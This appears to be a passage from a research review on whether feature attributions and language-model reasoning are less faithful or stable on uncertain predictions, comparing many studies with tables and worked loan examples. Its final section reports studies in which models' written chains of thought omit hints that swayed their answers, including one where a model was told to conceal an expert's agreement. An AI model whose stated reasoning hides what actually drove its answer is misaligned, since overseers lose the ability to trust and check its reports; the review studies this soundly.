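| Mean τ, all explanations | 0.740 | 0.821 | 0.879 |
| Mean τ, explanations kept | 0.777 | 0.937 | 0.965 |
| Stable share, all explanations | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Stable share, explanations kept | 74% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Stable share, explanations withheld | 55% | 63% | 75% |

On Dry Bean and Rice, nearly every remaining explanation was stable. But most of the withheld explanations were stable too, including three quarters of those on Rice. Some of the gain probably comes from filtering out the noisier copies, because the forest estimated its uncertainty on the noisy copy rather than the clean input.

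The benefit also depended on the model and method. For LIME explanations of a neural network, withholding the most uncertain half raised mean stability from 0.635 to 0.692 on Dry Bean and from 0.751 to 0.811 on Rice, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 on Wine Quality.

The first version, in which uncertain inputs get a more thorough explanation, has less support. Mikriukov and colleagues do not compare a method that takes little computation with one that takes more on the uncertain inputs. Extra computation can reduce sampling error in LIME or KernelSHAP, but it would not help TreeSHAP, which already calculates its values exactly. The instability they measured with TreeSHAP therefore comes from the forest's behavior around the input.

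Shaikhina and colleagues advise against using existing attribution methods where a model is uncertain. They would rather show users how much the attributions vary across models than leave the explanation out. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) argues against using predictive uncertainty to filter explanations, because uncertain predictions aren't guaranteed to be the ones with poor explanations. Its method instead trains a separate model to recognize poor explanations. But it counts plausibility to users as part of an explanation's quality, so the filter could reject a faithful explanation that people find odd.

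### Faithfulness scores near zero

Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that explanations are less faithful on uncertain inputs. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's attribution and the change in the prediction when that feature is hidden. In the invented loan model, with predictions in log-odds, this correlation would be 1 for both applicants because hiding a feature removes exactly its contribution.

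On Adult, exact Shapley values scored 0.00 on certain inputs and −0.01 on uncertain ones, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.23. The difference was statistically significant but only about 4% of a standard deviation. More importantly, random numbers would also score 0 on average, since correlations between two unrelated lists of 12 numbers, one per feature, average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.30. Because the method already scores no better than chance on certain inputs, this comparison can't show that it does worse on uncertain ones.

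The measure seems more likely to have failed than exact Shapley values are to be no better than random. A Shapley value averages over orders in which features are added, and the feature comes last in one twelfth of them. If the test uses the same reference, the effect it measures should therefore have a weight of one twelfth in each value, and the mean correlation should be above zero unless something else cancels that contribution.

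The other datasets add little evidence. Across the 14 combinations of dataset and method, the mean score was lower on uncertain inputs in nine, higher in three and the same to two decimal places in two. Integrated Gradients' score fell the most, from 0.00 to −0.11 on the reoffending data, while SmoothGrad's rose from 0.00 to 0.05 on the same data.

Monotonicity, which tests whether the model's performance improves steadily as features are restored in order of increasing importance, is better evidence, and its scores were well above zero. On Adult it fell from 0.88 to 0.85 for exact Shapley values and from 0.89 to 0.82 for KernelSHAP. On the breast cancer data it changed by no more than 0.01 for any method. The declines are modest, and without scores for a random order of features we can't tell how much of them is due to the explanations.

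### A removal test without random features

The removal test by Mikriukov and colleagues produced a much bigger difference. They took the 50 inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 chosen at random. In each input, they replaced the one to five top-ranked features with the median from the training data and measured the squared change in log-odds. The changes were substantially larger in the low-uncertainty group than in the other two. They infer that SHAP finds the features that matter on low-uncertainty inputs but fails to do so when uncertainty is high.

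In the random group, the inputs are chosen at random, and the test removes their top SHAP features as it does for the other groups. It doesn't remove random features from the same inputs, so it can't distinguish a score that moves further because the explanation is better from one that would move further whichever features were removed. This is a serious problem because log-odds shifts tend to grow with margin.

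The two loan applicants show how large this effect could be. Both have exact explanations, and A's approval is the clear one. The table gives the squared shift as the test removes features in order of absolute size.

| Features removed | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 12.96 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 16.81 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 20.25 | 0.25 |

By the reasoning of Mikriukov and colleagues, B's explanation would count as unfaithful. But removing two features at random gives an average squared shift of 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so A, the clear decision, scores higher even when no explanation is used to choose the features. A random baseline would have shown the part of the gap that doesn't depend on the explanations.

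The study used log-odds to avoid the compression of probabilities near 1. But a forest can give a probability of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the calculation needs a cap. The squared shift from certainty to an even chance is about 48 if probabilities are capped at 0.999, and about 191 if they are capped at 0.999999. The low-uncertainty group is most likely to contain probabilities of exactly 1, so its lead may depend partly on the cap.

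In a second test, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random noise to the data, retrained the models, and calculated the share of total absolute attribution that went to the original features. They tried up to ten noise columns per original column with a random forest and up to three with logistic regression. The share was consistently higher on low-uncertainty inputs, while attributions on high-uncertainty inputs shifted toward the noise columns.

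This result is better evidence about the models than about SHAP. If a forest splits on a noise column for a particular input, a faithful explanation has to give that column some credit. The noise columns' share of the credit can also be larger simply because the original features contribute little. Suppose the noise columns contribute 0.5 in absolute log-odds to each of two inputs, and the original features contribute 4.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. An exact explanation assigns the original features 90 percent of the credit for the first input and 50 percent for the second. The test is useful for finding inputs on which a model relies on irrelevant information, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful.

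### Disagreement among trees and closeness to the threshold

Neither of these studies separates close inputs from unfamiliar ones. For a random forest, the two kinds of uncertainty are especially hard to tell apart. Let $\theta$ be the probability that one tree gives to an answer and $p$ the average over all the trees. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) divides the total uncertainty as

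$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. The variance can't be larger than $p(1-p)$, so a forest that is nearly certain can't have a high variance. On Wine Quality the mean variance across trees was 0.083. Any input above that mean must have a probability between 0.09 and 0.91, which puts it within 2.3 in log-odds of an even chance. The high-uncertainty group therefore excludes very clear decisions by construction.

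The link becomes exact if every tree gives a probability of 0 or 1. The aleatoric term is then 0 and the variance equals $p(1-p)$, so sorting by variance is the same as sorting by closeness to 0.5. Trees come close to this when their leaves (the final groups of training cases) are pure. For example, a leaf with five cases of the same class gives a raw probability of 1 (*RCProb*, 2026). The trees in the study could grow 15 levels deep, which allows 32,768 leaves per tree, while Wine Quality had 4,547 training examples, so many of the leaves may well have been pure or nearly so.

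Suppose experts rate half of the wines with a certain chemical profile as good, so the uncertainty about these wines is purely aleatoric. Trees that keep splitting until their leaves are pure will memorize individual ratings, and trees trained on different samples will memorize different ones. About half of the trees will vote each way on such a wine, so the variance of their votes will be near its maximum of 0.25 and the wine will look epistemically uncertain.

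*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), which Mikriukov and colleagues cite for their forest estimates, smooths the leaf frequencies with a Laplace correction and measures uncertainty by entropy. With two classes, the correction lowers the probability for a pure leaf of five examples from 1 to 6/7 (0.86). If every leaf were pure and held five examples, the largest possible variance would fall to 0.13, but variance would still rank inputs exactly by how close they are to an even chance. The ranking becomes less reliable when leaves differ in size and purity.

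A similar effect occurs in other ensembles. If models disagree by a small amount in log-odds, the variance of their probabilities is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx [p(1-p)]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s),$$

where $s$ is the log-odds. The same disagreement in log-odds gives a variance 28 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.95. The uncertain inputs in the study by Shaikhina and colleagues may therefore also have been mostly close decisions, although they call them "out-of-distribution". In an appendix they do sort inputs by the distance of the probability from 0.5. Explanations of the more confident predictions were less complex, meaning that fewer features received most of the attribution. That is not a measure of faithfulness either, since a decision that depends on many features needs a complex explanation.

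If the groups mostly reflect margin, the stability results become more relevant to close decisions, but the removal test becomes less convincing because its score and its groups would both depend on margin.

### Faithfulness scored by confidence

Three studies from 2026 measure faithfulness directly and split the results by confidence or correctness. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) found that its faithfulness score depended on how strongly the model responded. The study used one pedestrian detector on two collections of driving footage, PIE and JAAD, with 100 detections in each third of the confidence range. It blacked out the image regions that an explanation ranked highest and measured the area under the curve of the detector's remaining response. A smaller area is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

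| | Low confidence | Middle | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, area | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| PIE, response before removal | 0.338 | 0.577 | 0.742 |
| JAAD, area | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.161 |
| JAAD, response before removal | 0.229 | 0.434 | 0.742 |

A weak initial response leaves less area under its curve from the start, which could explain why the areas imply that the least confident detections had the most faithful explanations. The rank correlation between area and initial response was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD, and Florez-Zela declines to interpret the difference between confidence groups. Dividing each mean area by the mean initial response gives 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for PIE and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 for JAAD, which removes most of the trend. The original trend is the opposite of the one in the removal test by Mikriukov and colleagues, and the scoring method could produce much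 of the difference in both cases.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares explanations for correct and incorrect answers from a model that answers questions about images. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so the comparison offers only indirect evidence about close decisions. On one benchmark, a score based on deleting the highest-ranked parts of the input was worse on incorrect answers for all eight explanation methods. For the best method, it was 0.344 on correct answers and 0.374 on incorrect ones, where lower is better. A score based on inserting those parts was worse on incorrect answers for five methods and better for three.

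The best-controlled comparison is *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026), which studied decision models of the kind Delaunay tested. For each short request to a voice assistant, the models chose among five intents, such as setting a reminder. The researchers divided each request into at most eight pieces and ran the model on every combination of pieces. That let them calculate exact Shapley values and compare the removal order those values give with every other order for the same request (up to 40,320 orders in all). The score is the share of orders that the Shapley order beats, with ties counting half. This score lowers the risk that a confident decision scores well only because its log-odds have further to fall.

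For Laya, a model with public weights, more confident decisions had slightly more faithful explanations in all four combinations of model and language, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.25. Each additional unit of log-odds raised the faithfulness score by 0.004 to 0.010, and the average score was between 0.93 and 0.95. A log-odds difference of 4, like the one between applicants A and B, would therefore correspond to a score difference of only 0.016 to 0.04. For a second model, Jev, which is available only through an interface that rounds its probabilities, the direction was clear in just one of four cases.

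Brom and Li used a different score and an explanation method that needs less compute. They removed single words, ranked them by how much the probability fell, and then deleted them in that order. On average, this lowered the probability faster than deleting words at random. More confident decisions had more faithful explanations in two of the four Laya configurations and less faithful ones in the other two, with rank correlations between −0.38 and +0.25.

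Two Portuguese requests show why the model's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. The first asked about the time difference between California and New York. The word "horária" accounted for 0.995 of the model's probability of 0.997, and the explanation identified that word. The second asked for notifications about calendar events. The probability was 0.9999, and removing any single word made no difference because several words each carried enough evidence. Single-word removal therefore could not identify what the model relied on, even though the decision was far from the threshold.

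## Attribution studies that find no link, or the reverse

Confident decisions may often have redundant evidence, as the calendar request did, which could make them harder to explain than close ones. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) found a similar pattern in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* when they compared attribution methods with one another. In three other studies, the link between uncertainty and the quality of explanations disappeared or changed direction from one dataset to the next.

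### Methods that agree less on easy inputs

Jukić and colleagues trained two text classifiers, a recurrent network and the small language model DistilBERT. They explained each classifier with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes credit backwards through the network's layers) and a Shapley-based variant of each. They measured agreement between two methods by the Pearson correlation of the scores they gave to the words of a text, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

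The texts were sorted by how often the classifier labeled them correctly during training, which went through the data five times with a check after each pass. A text was easy if the label was right all five times, ambiguous if it was right two or three times, and hard if it was never right. The table gives the average agreement over all pairs of methods.

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
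| SUBJ (subjective or objective text) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST (sentiment of short film reviews) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| TREC (type of question) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDB (sentiment of long film reviews) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

In every dataset, the methods agreed most on the ambiguous texts. The figures for each group of texts appear to be for DistilBERT, because the recurrent network averaged 0.66 on SUBJ, higher than the figure for any group. DistilBERT averaged 0.31 over all of SUBJ, close to its 0.28 for easy texts, so the average alone would not have shown the higher agreement on ambiguous ones.

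Agreement on hard texts was also lower than on ambiguous ones. With two possible labels, a classifier that gives the right label a very low probability must give the wrong one a high probability, so it was probably confident and wrong on many of the hard texts. This suggests the difference has more to do with confidence than with whether the answer is right.

Training history is only a rough guide to margin, though. Suppose the classifier gives a text's correct label probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 after the five passes. The text counts as ambiguous because the classifier got it right twice, and the average probability is 0.49. But the finished classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, a margin of 2.9 in log-odds at a threshold of 0.5. Some of the ambiguous texts may therefore have been clear decisions by the end of training.

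Jukić and colleagues suggest that the methods work poorly on easy texts because the classifier responds too little to small changes in them. If a review contains many words that each point to the right label, changing one hardly affects the output, so gradient-based methods have little signal to use. An ambiguous text has evidence for both labels, so a small change can affect the output a lot. To support this, they measured how strongly the classifier's internal representation of a text responded to small changes in the input. This sensitivity had a correlation of −0.39 with the average probability of the correct label during training, and 0.46 with how much that probability varied between training passes.

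Another of their experiments casts some doubt on this explanation. They retrained the classifiers with a penalty, called tying, that keeps the internal vector for each word close to the word's original input vector. Tying removed the correlation between sharpness and training history, so if flatness had caused the gap in agreement, the gap should have mostly closed. Agreement rose in every group, but the average gap between easy and ambiguous texts fell only from 0.14 to 0.13, and on SUBJ it grew from 0.20 to 0.22. This isn't a clean test, because the sharpness correlations are averages over all four datasets, but it leaves the cause of the gap unclear.

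The choice of Pearson's correlation also matters. Jukić and colleagues give an example in which two methods score the seven words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score, but they rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, while Kendall's τ is −0.43. Studies that compare rankings, as Mikriukov and colleagues did with τ, can therefore record large changes when features that hardly matter switch order.

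These results don't show that explanations of ambiguous texts are more faithful. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that treating agreement as evidence of faithfulness assumes most of the methods are close to the truth, and that they cannot verify this. On the recurrent network, DeepLIFT and its Shapley variant had a correlation of 1 on all four datasets, probably because they do nearly the same calculation. Any error in one would also be in the other. One of the methods could also be right about every easy text, despite the low agreement on those texts.

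### Models that agree on the answer but not on the reasons

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel compared explanations across models instead of methods. A lender could usually have trained many models that perform about equally well, and which one it uses may depend on a random seed. They asked whether an applicant would get the same reasons from each model, and whether epistemic uncertainty would identify the applicants whose reasons would differ.

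Epistemic uncertainty can be zero even when models' attributions differ, because it depends only on the models' outputs for the applicant, while attributions depend on how those outputs change when the features change. Suppose one model scores applicants in log-odds as $2u$ and another as $2v$, where $u$ is payment history and $v$ is income. If people with good payment histories nearly always have high incomes, both models will be about equally accurate. Both give an applicant with $u = v = 1$ a repayment probability of 0.88, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. Yet the exact attributions, measured from an applicant with $u = v = 0$, are (2, 0) for one model and (0, 2) for the other.

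Brunet and colleagues show the same thing with neural networks. They trained 200 networks on an artificial dataset with two features, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3 percent, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3 to 93.6 percent. They then mapped epistemic uncertainty and the similarity of the networks' gradients across the input space. Uncertainty rose where data were scarce, but it poorly predicted whether the gradients matched. At one input they highlight, the networks gave nearly the same probability while their gradients pointed in very different directions.

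For linear models, they work out when two equally good models can give a feature opposite signs. In a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights), the Shapley value of feature $k$ is $\theta_k x_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the weight and $x_k$ is the applicant's value. If a model counts as equally good when its loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, and the features are independent, then $\theta_k$ can be anywhere within

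$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_{n,k}^2 + \alpha}}$$

of its best value, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a mean square of 1 and no penalty, this distance is 0.1. A feature whose best weight is 0.05 can therefore count for an applicant in one model and against the same applicant in another, while a feature with a weight of 0.5 can't change sign. The range is wider for features that are strongly correlated with each other.

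This formula doesn't include an applicant's distance from the threshold. If a feature's weight can change sign, so can its contribution for every applicant with a nonzero value of that feature, whether the decision is close or clear.

The main experiments used three datasets, covering missed credit card payments, serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) and car insurance claims. For each dataset, Brunet and colleagues made two collections of models. One had 100 copies of the best design with different random seeds, and the other had the best 36 of 1,224 models of various designs. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people and compared every pair of models within a collection. The table shows how often the explanations conflicted when a sample of training examples served as the reference.

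| | Credit card | Give Me Some Credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different top three, models differ only in seed | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different top three, best 36 models | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Contradiction in top five, models differ only in seed | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Contradiction in top five, best 36 models | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The top three count as different if they contain different features or if a shared feature has the opposite sign. A contradiction is a feature in one model's top five that has the opposite sign in the other model. The models' decisions differed much less than their reasons. Two models gave different decisions for 4 to 13 percent of applicants when the threshold was set to accept half of them.

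Epistemic uncertainty was a weak predictor of which people had conflicting explanations. Brunet and colleagues correlated each person's uncertainty with how much the models agreed on the top five features and their signs. Across the experimental settings, the rank correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 on the credit card and insurance data. They ranged from −0.34 to −0.58 on Give Me Some Credit, where more uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations. A lender that withheld explanations from uncertain applicants would have removed some of the conflicts on that dataset but hardly any on the other two.

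Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that these conflicts don't mean any of the explanations are unfaithful. The practical problem is that an applicant may spend a year acting on reasons that no longer apply after the lender retrains the model.

### Uncertain texts and the words that people mark

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, tested whether explanations of uncertain predictions are less plausible. They used five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and three datasets in which people had marked the words that mattered for the label. They ranked the words of each text with four gradient-based methods and measured plausibility as the average precision of each ranking, which is high when the marked words come near the top.

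To create uncertainty, they altered up to 95 percent of the words in a text. The changes ranged from synonyms and typing errors to blanked-out words and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction and by an MC Dropout estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the range of rank correlations between uncertainty and plausibility across all models, explanation methods and uncertainty measures, for texts the model labeled correctly. A positive number means explanations were more plausible when the model was less certain.

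| Dataset | Original texts only | Including altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 62 texts) | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| SemEval (sentiment of tweets, 1,659 texts) | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain (hate speech, 1,142 texts) | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

On the two larger datasets, every correlation was positive. On the film reviews, the correlations were mostly negative, but most of these were within about 0.25 of zero, and with only 62 original texts, correlations that small could be due to chance.

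Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data. Tweets contain misspellings and slang, so models trained on them may learn to find the important words even in a confusing text. In the hate speech data, they also found leetspeak (disguised spellings such as "h0e") in the offensive classes but not in the neutral one. Leetspeak might make a model more confident while making its explanation less plausible, which would produce a positive correlation. However, the correlations on that dataset were generally higher before the researchers altered any texts, so leetspeak can't be the main reason. They also found that the explanations did not give high scores to leetspeak words.

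Another possibility is that people tend to mark more words in uncertain posts, which would make the explanations look more plausible without being any better. If people mark one word in a ten-word text, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.29. If they mark five, it is 0.61. The study doesn't subtract a random baseline for each text, so its correlations could include this effect.

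Marjanović and colleagues offer some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness were related here. Altering the words that people marked generally hurt accuracy more than altering words chosen at random or by the model's gradients. The marked words therefore affected the models' predictions on the whole, but this result is also an average. On uncertain texts, a model may have relied on words that nobody marked, and a faithful explanation would then have low plausibility.

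### Repeated runs on the same model

The rerun study in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* comes closest to a comparison by margin. Its uncertain predictions have probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6, and its certain ones have probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. If the operating threshold is 0.5, the uncertain predictions are close decisions, within 0.41 log-odds of the threshold, and the certain ones are clear decisions, at least 2.2 log-odds away.

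The study used five types of model and four datasets (one on income, one on diabetes and two on different kinds of credit risk). With each model fixed, the researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times per input and compared all ten pairs of runs. The results varied between runs because SHAP fills in missing features from a random sample of the training data (100 rows here) and may also try only some of the possible combinations of features.

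We can learn more about accuracy from this kind of instability than from differences between models. All five runs estimate the same Shapley values for the same model, so when two runs give different top-three lists, at least one list is wrong about those values. Larger samples can reduce the error. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three for a transformer model differed in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19 percent with 1,600.

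Stable results can still be inaccurate. Replacing the random sample with 100 representative points from a clustering algorithm made results much more consistent across runs. But for a decision tree on the same dataset, the top three features failed to match the result from the full training data in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent under random sampling.

Give Me Some Credit was also the dataset where the usual order reversed. For several types of model, explanations varied more when the prediction was certain than when it was uncertain. The researchers suggest that attributions for the certain predictions were small and close together on this dataset.

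Additivity offers a possible reason why this happened on one dataset and not on another. Attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the background sample. Only 6.7 percent of people in Give Me Some Credit had a serious delinquency, compared with 43.7 percent who belonged to the higher-income class in the income data. If each model's average prediction is close to the corresponding rate, the totals for typical predictions look like this:

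| | Certain prediction | Its attributions add up to | Uncertain prediction | Its attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.03 | −0.037 | 0.50 | 0.433 |
| Income | 0.95 | 0.513 | 0.50 | 0.063 |

On the credit data, the confident prediction is the one near the average, so its ten feature attributions sum to only 0.037. On the income data, it is the uncertain one. A small total doesn't guarantee small attributions, because large ones can cancel, and the researchers caution that their comparison doesn't identify class imbalance as the cause. If it is the cause, what matters is the prediction's distance from the reference rather than from the threshold.

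The lender's choice of reference applicant would then matter. If that applicant were near the decision boundary, the attributions for close decisions would sum to almost zero, and their rankings might become the least stable.

Explanations of confident predictions can also be unstable when the predictions are far from the average. A transformer trained on German credit data gave one applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. One run of SHAP attributed this prediction to loan size, existing credit lines and loan length, while another attributed it to savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, the contribution of loan size ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, moving it between sixth and first place. No feature appeared in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

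This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the data, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Confident refusals on this dataset therefore usually had fairly stable explanations, but nobody could tell from the probability of 0.94 that this applicant's explanation was unstable.

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, also studied variation between runs, but they compared each input with the nearest point on the decision boundary. They explained both repeatedly with LIME, and the explanations of the boundary point varied more in 94 percent of cases.

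Among ordinary inputs, explanations seemed to be unstable mainly because several boundary points were nearly the same distance from the input. Each run of LIME may sample around a different one, and the boundary may slope differently at each. Madaan and colleagues predicted that an explanation would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5 percent farther away than the nearest. Across two datasets and two methods, 89 percent of the explanations they predicted to be stable were stable, and they correctly identified 95 percent of all the stable ones.

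The rule depends on the search algorithm, because a smooth boundary always has other points almost as near as the nearest one. Still, it is consistent with the argument that the boundary's shape can matter more than the distance to it. An input far from the boundary but midway between two parts of it would fail the test, and an input very close to a straight boundary could pass.

### How far the designs explain the conflict

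The table covers the studies that compared attributions on more and less certain inputs. The last column shows how explanations did on the less certain ones.

| Study | What sorted the inputs | What it measured | Less certain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikhina and colleagues | Disagreement among retrained models | Variance of attributions across models | Mostly worse |
| Shaikhina and colleagues | Disagreement among retrained models | Faithfulness, by hiding one feature at a time | Unclear, scores near zero |
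| Mikriukov and colleagues | Disagreement within one model or a stand-in | Stability when the input changes | Worse |
| Mikriukov and colleagues | Disagreement among trees | Faithfulness, by removing top features | Worse, but without a random baseline |
| Zhu and colleagues | Aleatoric uncertainty | Stability when the input changes | Worse on most datasets |
| Madaan and colleagues | On the boundary or not | Stability between runs | Worse |
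| *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* | Probability | Stability between runs | Usually worse, reversed on one dataset for several models |
| Brunet and colleagues | Disagreement among equally good models | Agreement on top features across models | No clear link on two datasets, worse on one |
| Jukić and colleagues | Training history | Agreement between methods | Better |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Entropy and MC Dropout | Plausibility | Better on two datasets, worse or no link on one |
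| Florez-Zela | Confidence | Faithfulness, by blacking out image regions | Better, but mostly because of the scoring |
| *Tracing the Evidence* | Whether the answer was correct | Faithfulness, by deletion and insertion | Worse by deletion, mixed by insertion |
| Brom and Li | Confidence | Faithfulness, compared with other removal orders | Slightly worse for one model, mixed otherwise |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different properties. Most of the studies that found worse explanations measured stability, while the clearest results in the other direction concern plausibility and agreement between methods. These results can all be true of the same inputs. For a glowing film review, Integrated Gradients might highlight "superb" and DeepLIFT might highlight "moving" on every run. Each explanation would be stable, but the two methods would disagree.

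Shaikhina and colleagues and Brunet and colleagues both compared Shapley values across models with similar performance, and their choice of measure could explain why their results differ. Suppose two models with an average prediction of 0.5 give an applicant 0.9 and 0.6, and the attributions for two features are (0.30, 0.10) and (0.075, 0.025). The models disagree about the prediction and the size of each contribution, which raises the variance that Shaikhina and colleagues measured. But both explanations rank the features in the same order with the same signs, so Brunet and colleagues would record perfect agreement. The studies also differ in that one compared the most uncertain inputs with the rest, while the other calculated a correlation over all inputs.

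The studies disagree much less about faithfulness itself. None of the four that found no link or a reversal tested faithfulness directly, so they don't show that explanations of close decisions are as faithful as those of clear ones. Among the studies that did test it, Brom and Li's comparison had the best controls, and it found that explanations of less confident decisions were only slightly less faithful.

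Differences in design can't explain everything, though, because three of the studies found different patterns on different datasets with the same sorting and measure. Some of that variation probably comes from the data, such as how strongly the features are correlated or how far a typical confident prediction is from the average.

The Give Me Some Credit dataset appears in two of the studies. Brunet and colleagues found less consistent explanations for uncertain predictions on it, while *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports the reverse for several types of model. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because one study compared models and the other compared runs. But Brunet and colleagues gave the rare delinquent borrowers extra weight in training, which raises the predicted probabilities and should move the average prediction further from those for the safest borrowers. Attributions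 for the safest borrowers would then add up to larger totals and might be easier to rank consistently. If this partly explains the difference, whether clear or close cases have the less stable explanations can depend on how a lender weights its training data.

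## Whether a language model's written reasoning is less faithful when it is unsure

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The model produces each new word based on everything written so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer, whereas a feature attribution calculated afterwards cannot. But the reasoning doesn't always affect the answer, which may in effect be fixed before the model writes anything, or may depend on something in the question that the reasoning leaves out.

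Researchers use different tests for these two failures. To see whether an answer depends on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, for example, and check whether the answer changes. To see whether the reasoning leaves something out, they add a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert favors option B. If the hint changes the answer and the model doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful. Anthropic ran this second test on reasoning models in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Jia and Mu (2026) cite in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it relied on about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent, but the rates varied with the setting and were often below 20 percent.

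A model's written reasoning can pass a test of whether it affects the answer but fail a test of whether it discloses what influenced the answer. Suppose an expert's note leads a model to choose B, and the model then writes an argument for B that doesn't mention the note. Editing the argument may well change the answer, because the model was using it, but the argument still omits the note that led the model to write it.

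Researchers who edit models' written reasoning mostly find that models depend on it more when questions are hard for them, contrary to the usual worry. The main contrary result concerns only the last step, from the reasoning to the answer, and much of the effect could come from how the researchers scored it.

### Difficulty, confidence and closeness

Most of these studies sort questions by difficulty or by confidence, and neither is the same as margin. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a group of models that get it wrong. Confidence is how sure one model is of one answer. A problem that seven of eight models get wrong is difficult, but any of the eight may be sure of its answer.

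Bao and colleagues found that, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, the average entropy of a model's next-word predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 with difficulty. The correlation was about 0.51 for semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's final answers vary when it attempts the same problem several times. Sorting questions by difficulty therefore sorts them only loosely by confidence, and how loosely depends on how confidence is measured.

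A chain of thought can also change the margin between options, so a decision that was close at the start can look clear by the end. Before reasoning, a model might give option A a probability of 0.45 and option B 0.40. After three paragraphs in favor of A, it might give A 0.99. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning made models that answer questions about images more confident whether or not their answers were right, apparently because the high probability reflected consistency with the text they had just written.

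### Depending on steps that the argument doesn't need

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested whether the steps that affect a model's answer are the ones its argument presents as support. Their models worked in numbered steps to solve mathematics problems and answer questions that require combining facts from several documents. A separate language model then picked out the smallest set of steps sufficient to justify the answer.

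Next, they calculated the model's predictions for the answer three times: with the question and all the steps ($p_{\text{all}}$), with the question and only the supporting steps ($p_{\text{sup}}$), and with the question alone ($p_{\text{q}}$). The unfaithfulness of the answer is

$$U = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}, \qquad D_1 = \text{KL}(p_{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_{\text{sup}}), \qquad D_2 = \text{KL}(p_{\text{sup}} \,\|\, p_{\text{q}}),$$

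where KL is the divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical. $D_1$ is the influence of the steps that the argument doesn't need, and $D_2$ is the influence of the steps that it does. The same calculation for every step, added up, gives a score for the whole chain.

The definition can be harsh on a model that checks its work. If a model solves an equation in step 1, checks the solution in step 2 and then answers, step 1 is enough to justify the answer, so any confidence the model gained from the check counts as unfaithful. But the score does respond to hidden influences. When Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert agreed with its original answer, and instructed it not to reveal this, the average unfaithfulness of its answers on one mathematics dataset rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent.

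Answers with higher entropy were more unfaithful in all ten combinations of model and dataset, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The score for the chain as a whole had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.24 with answer entropy. Neither score was consistently linked to whether the answer was correct.

### Whether the measure has to rise with entropy

The formula doesn't necessarily give unsure answers worse scores. If the supporting steps leave a model at an even chance and the other steps raise the probability to 0.998, the final answer is nearly certain but $D_1$ is large.

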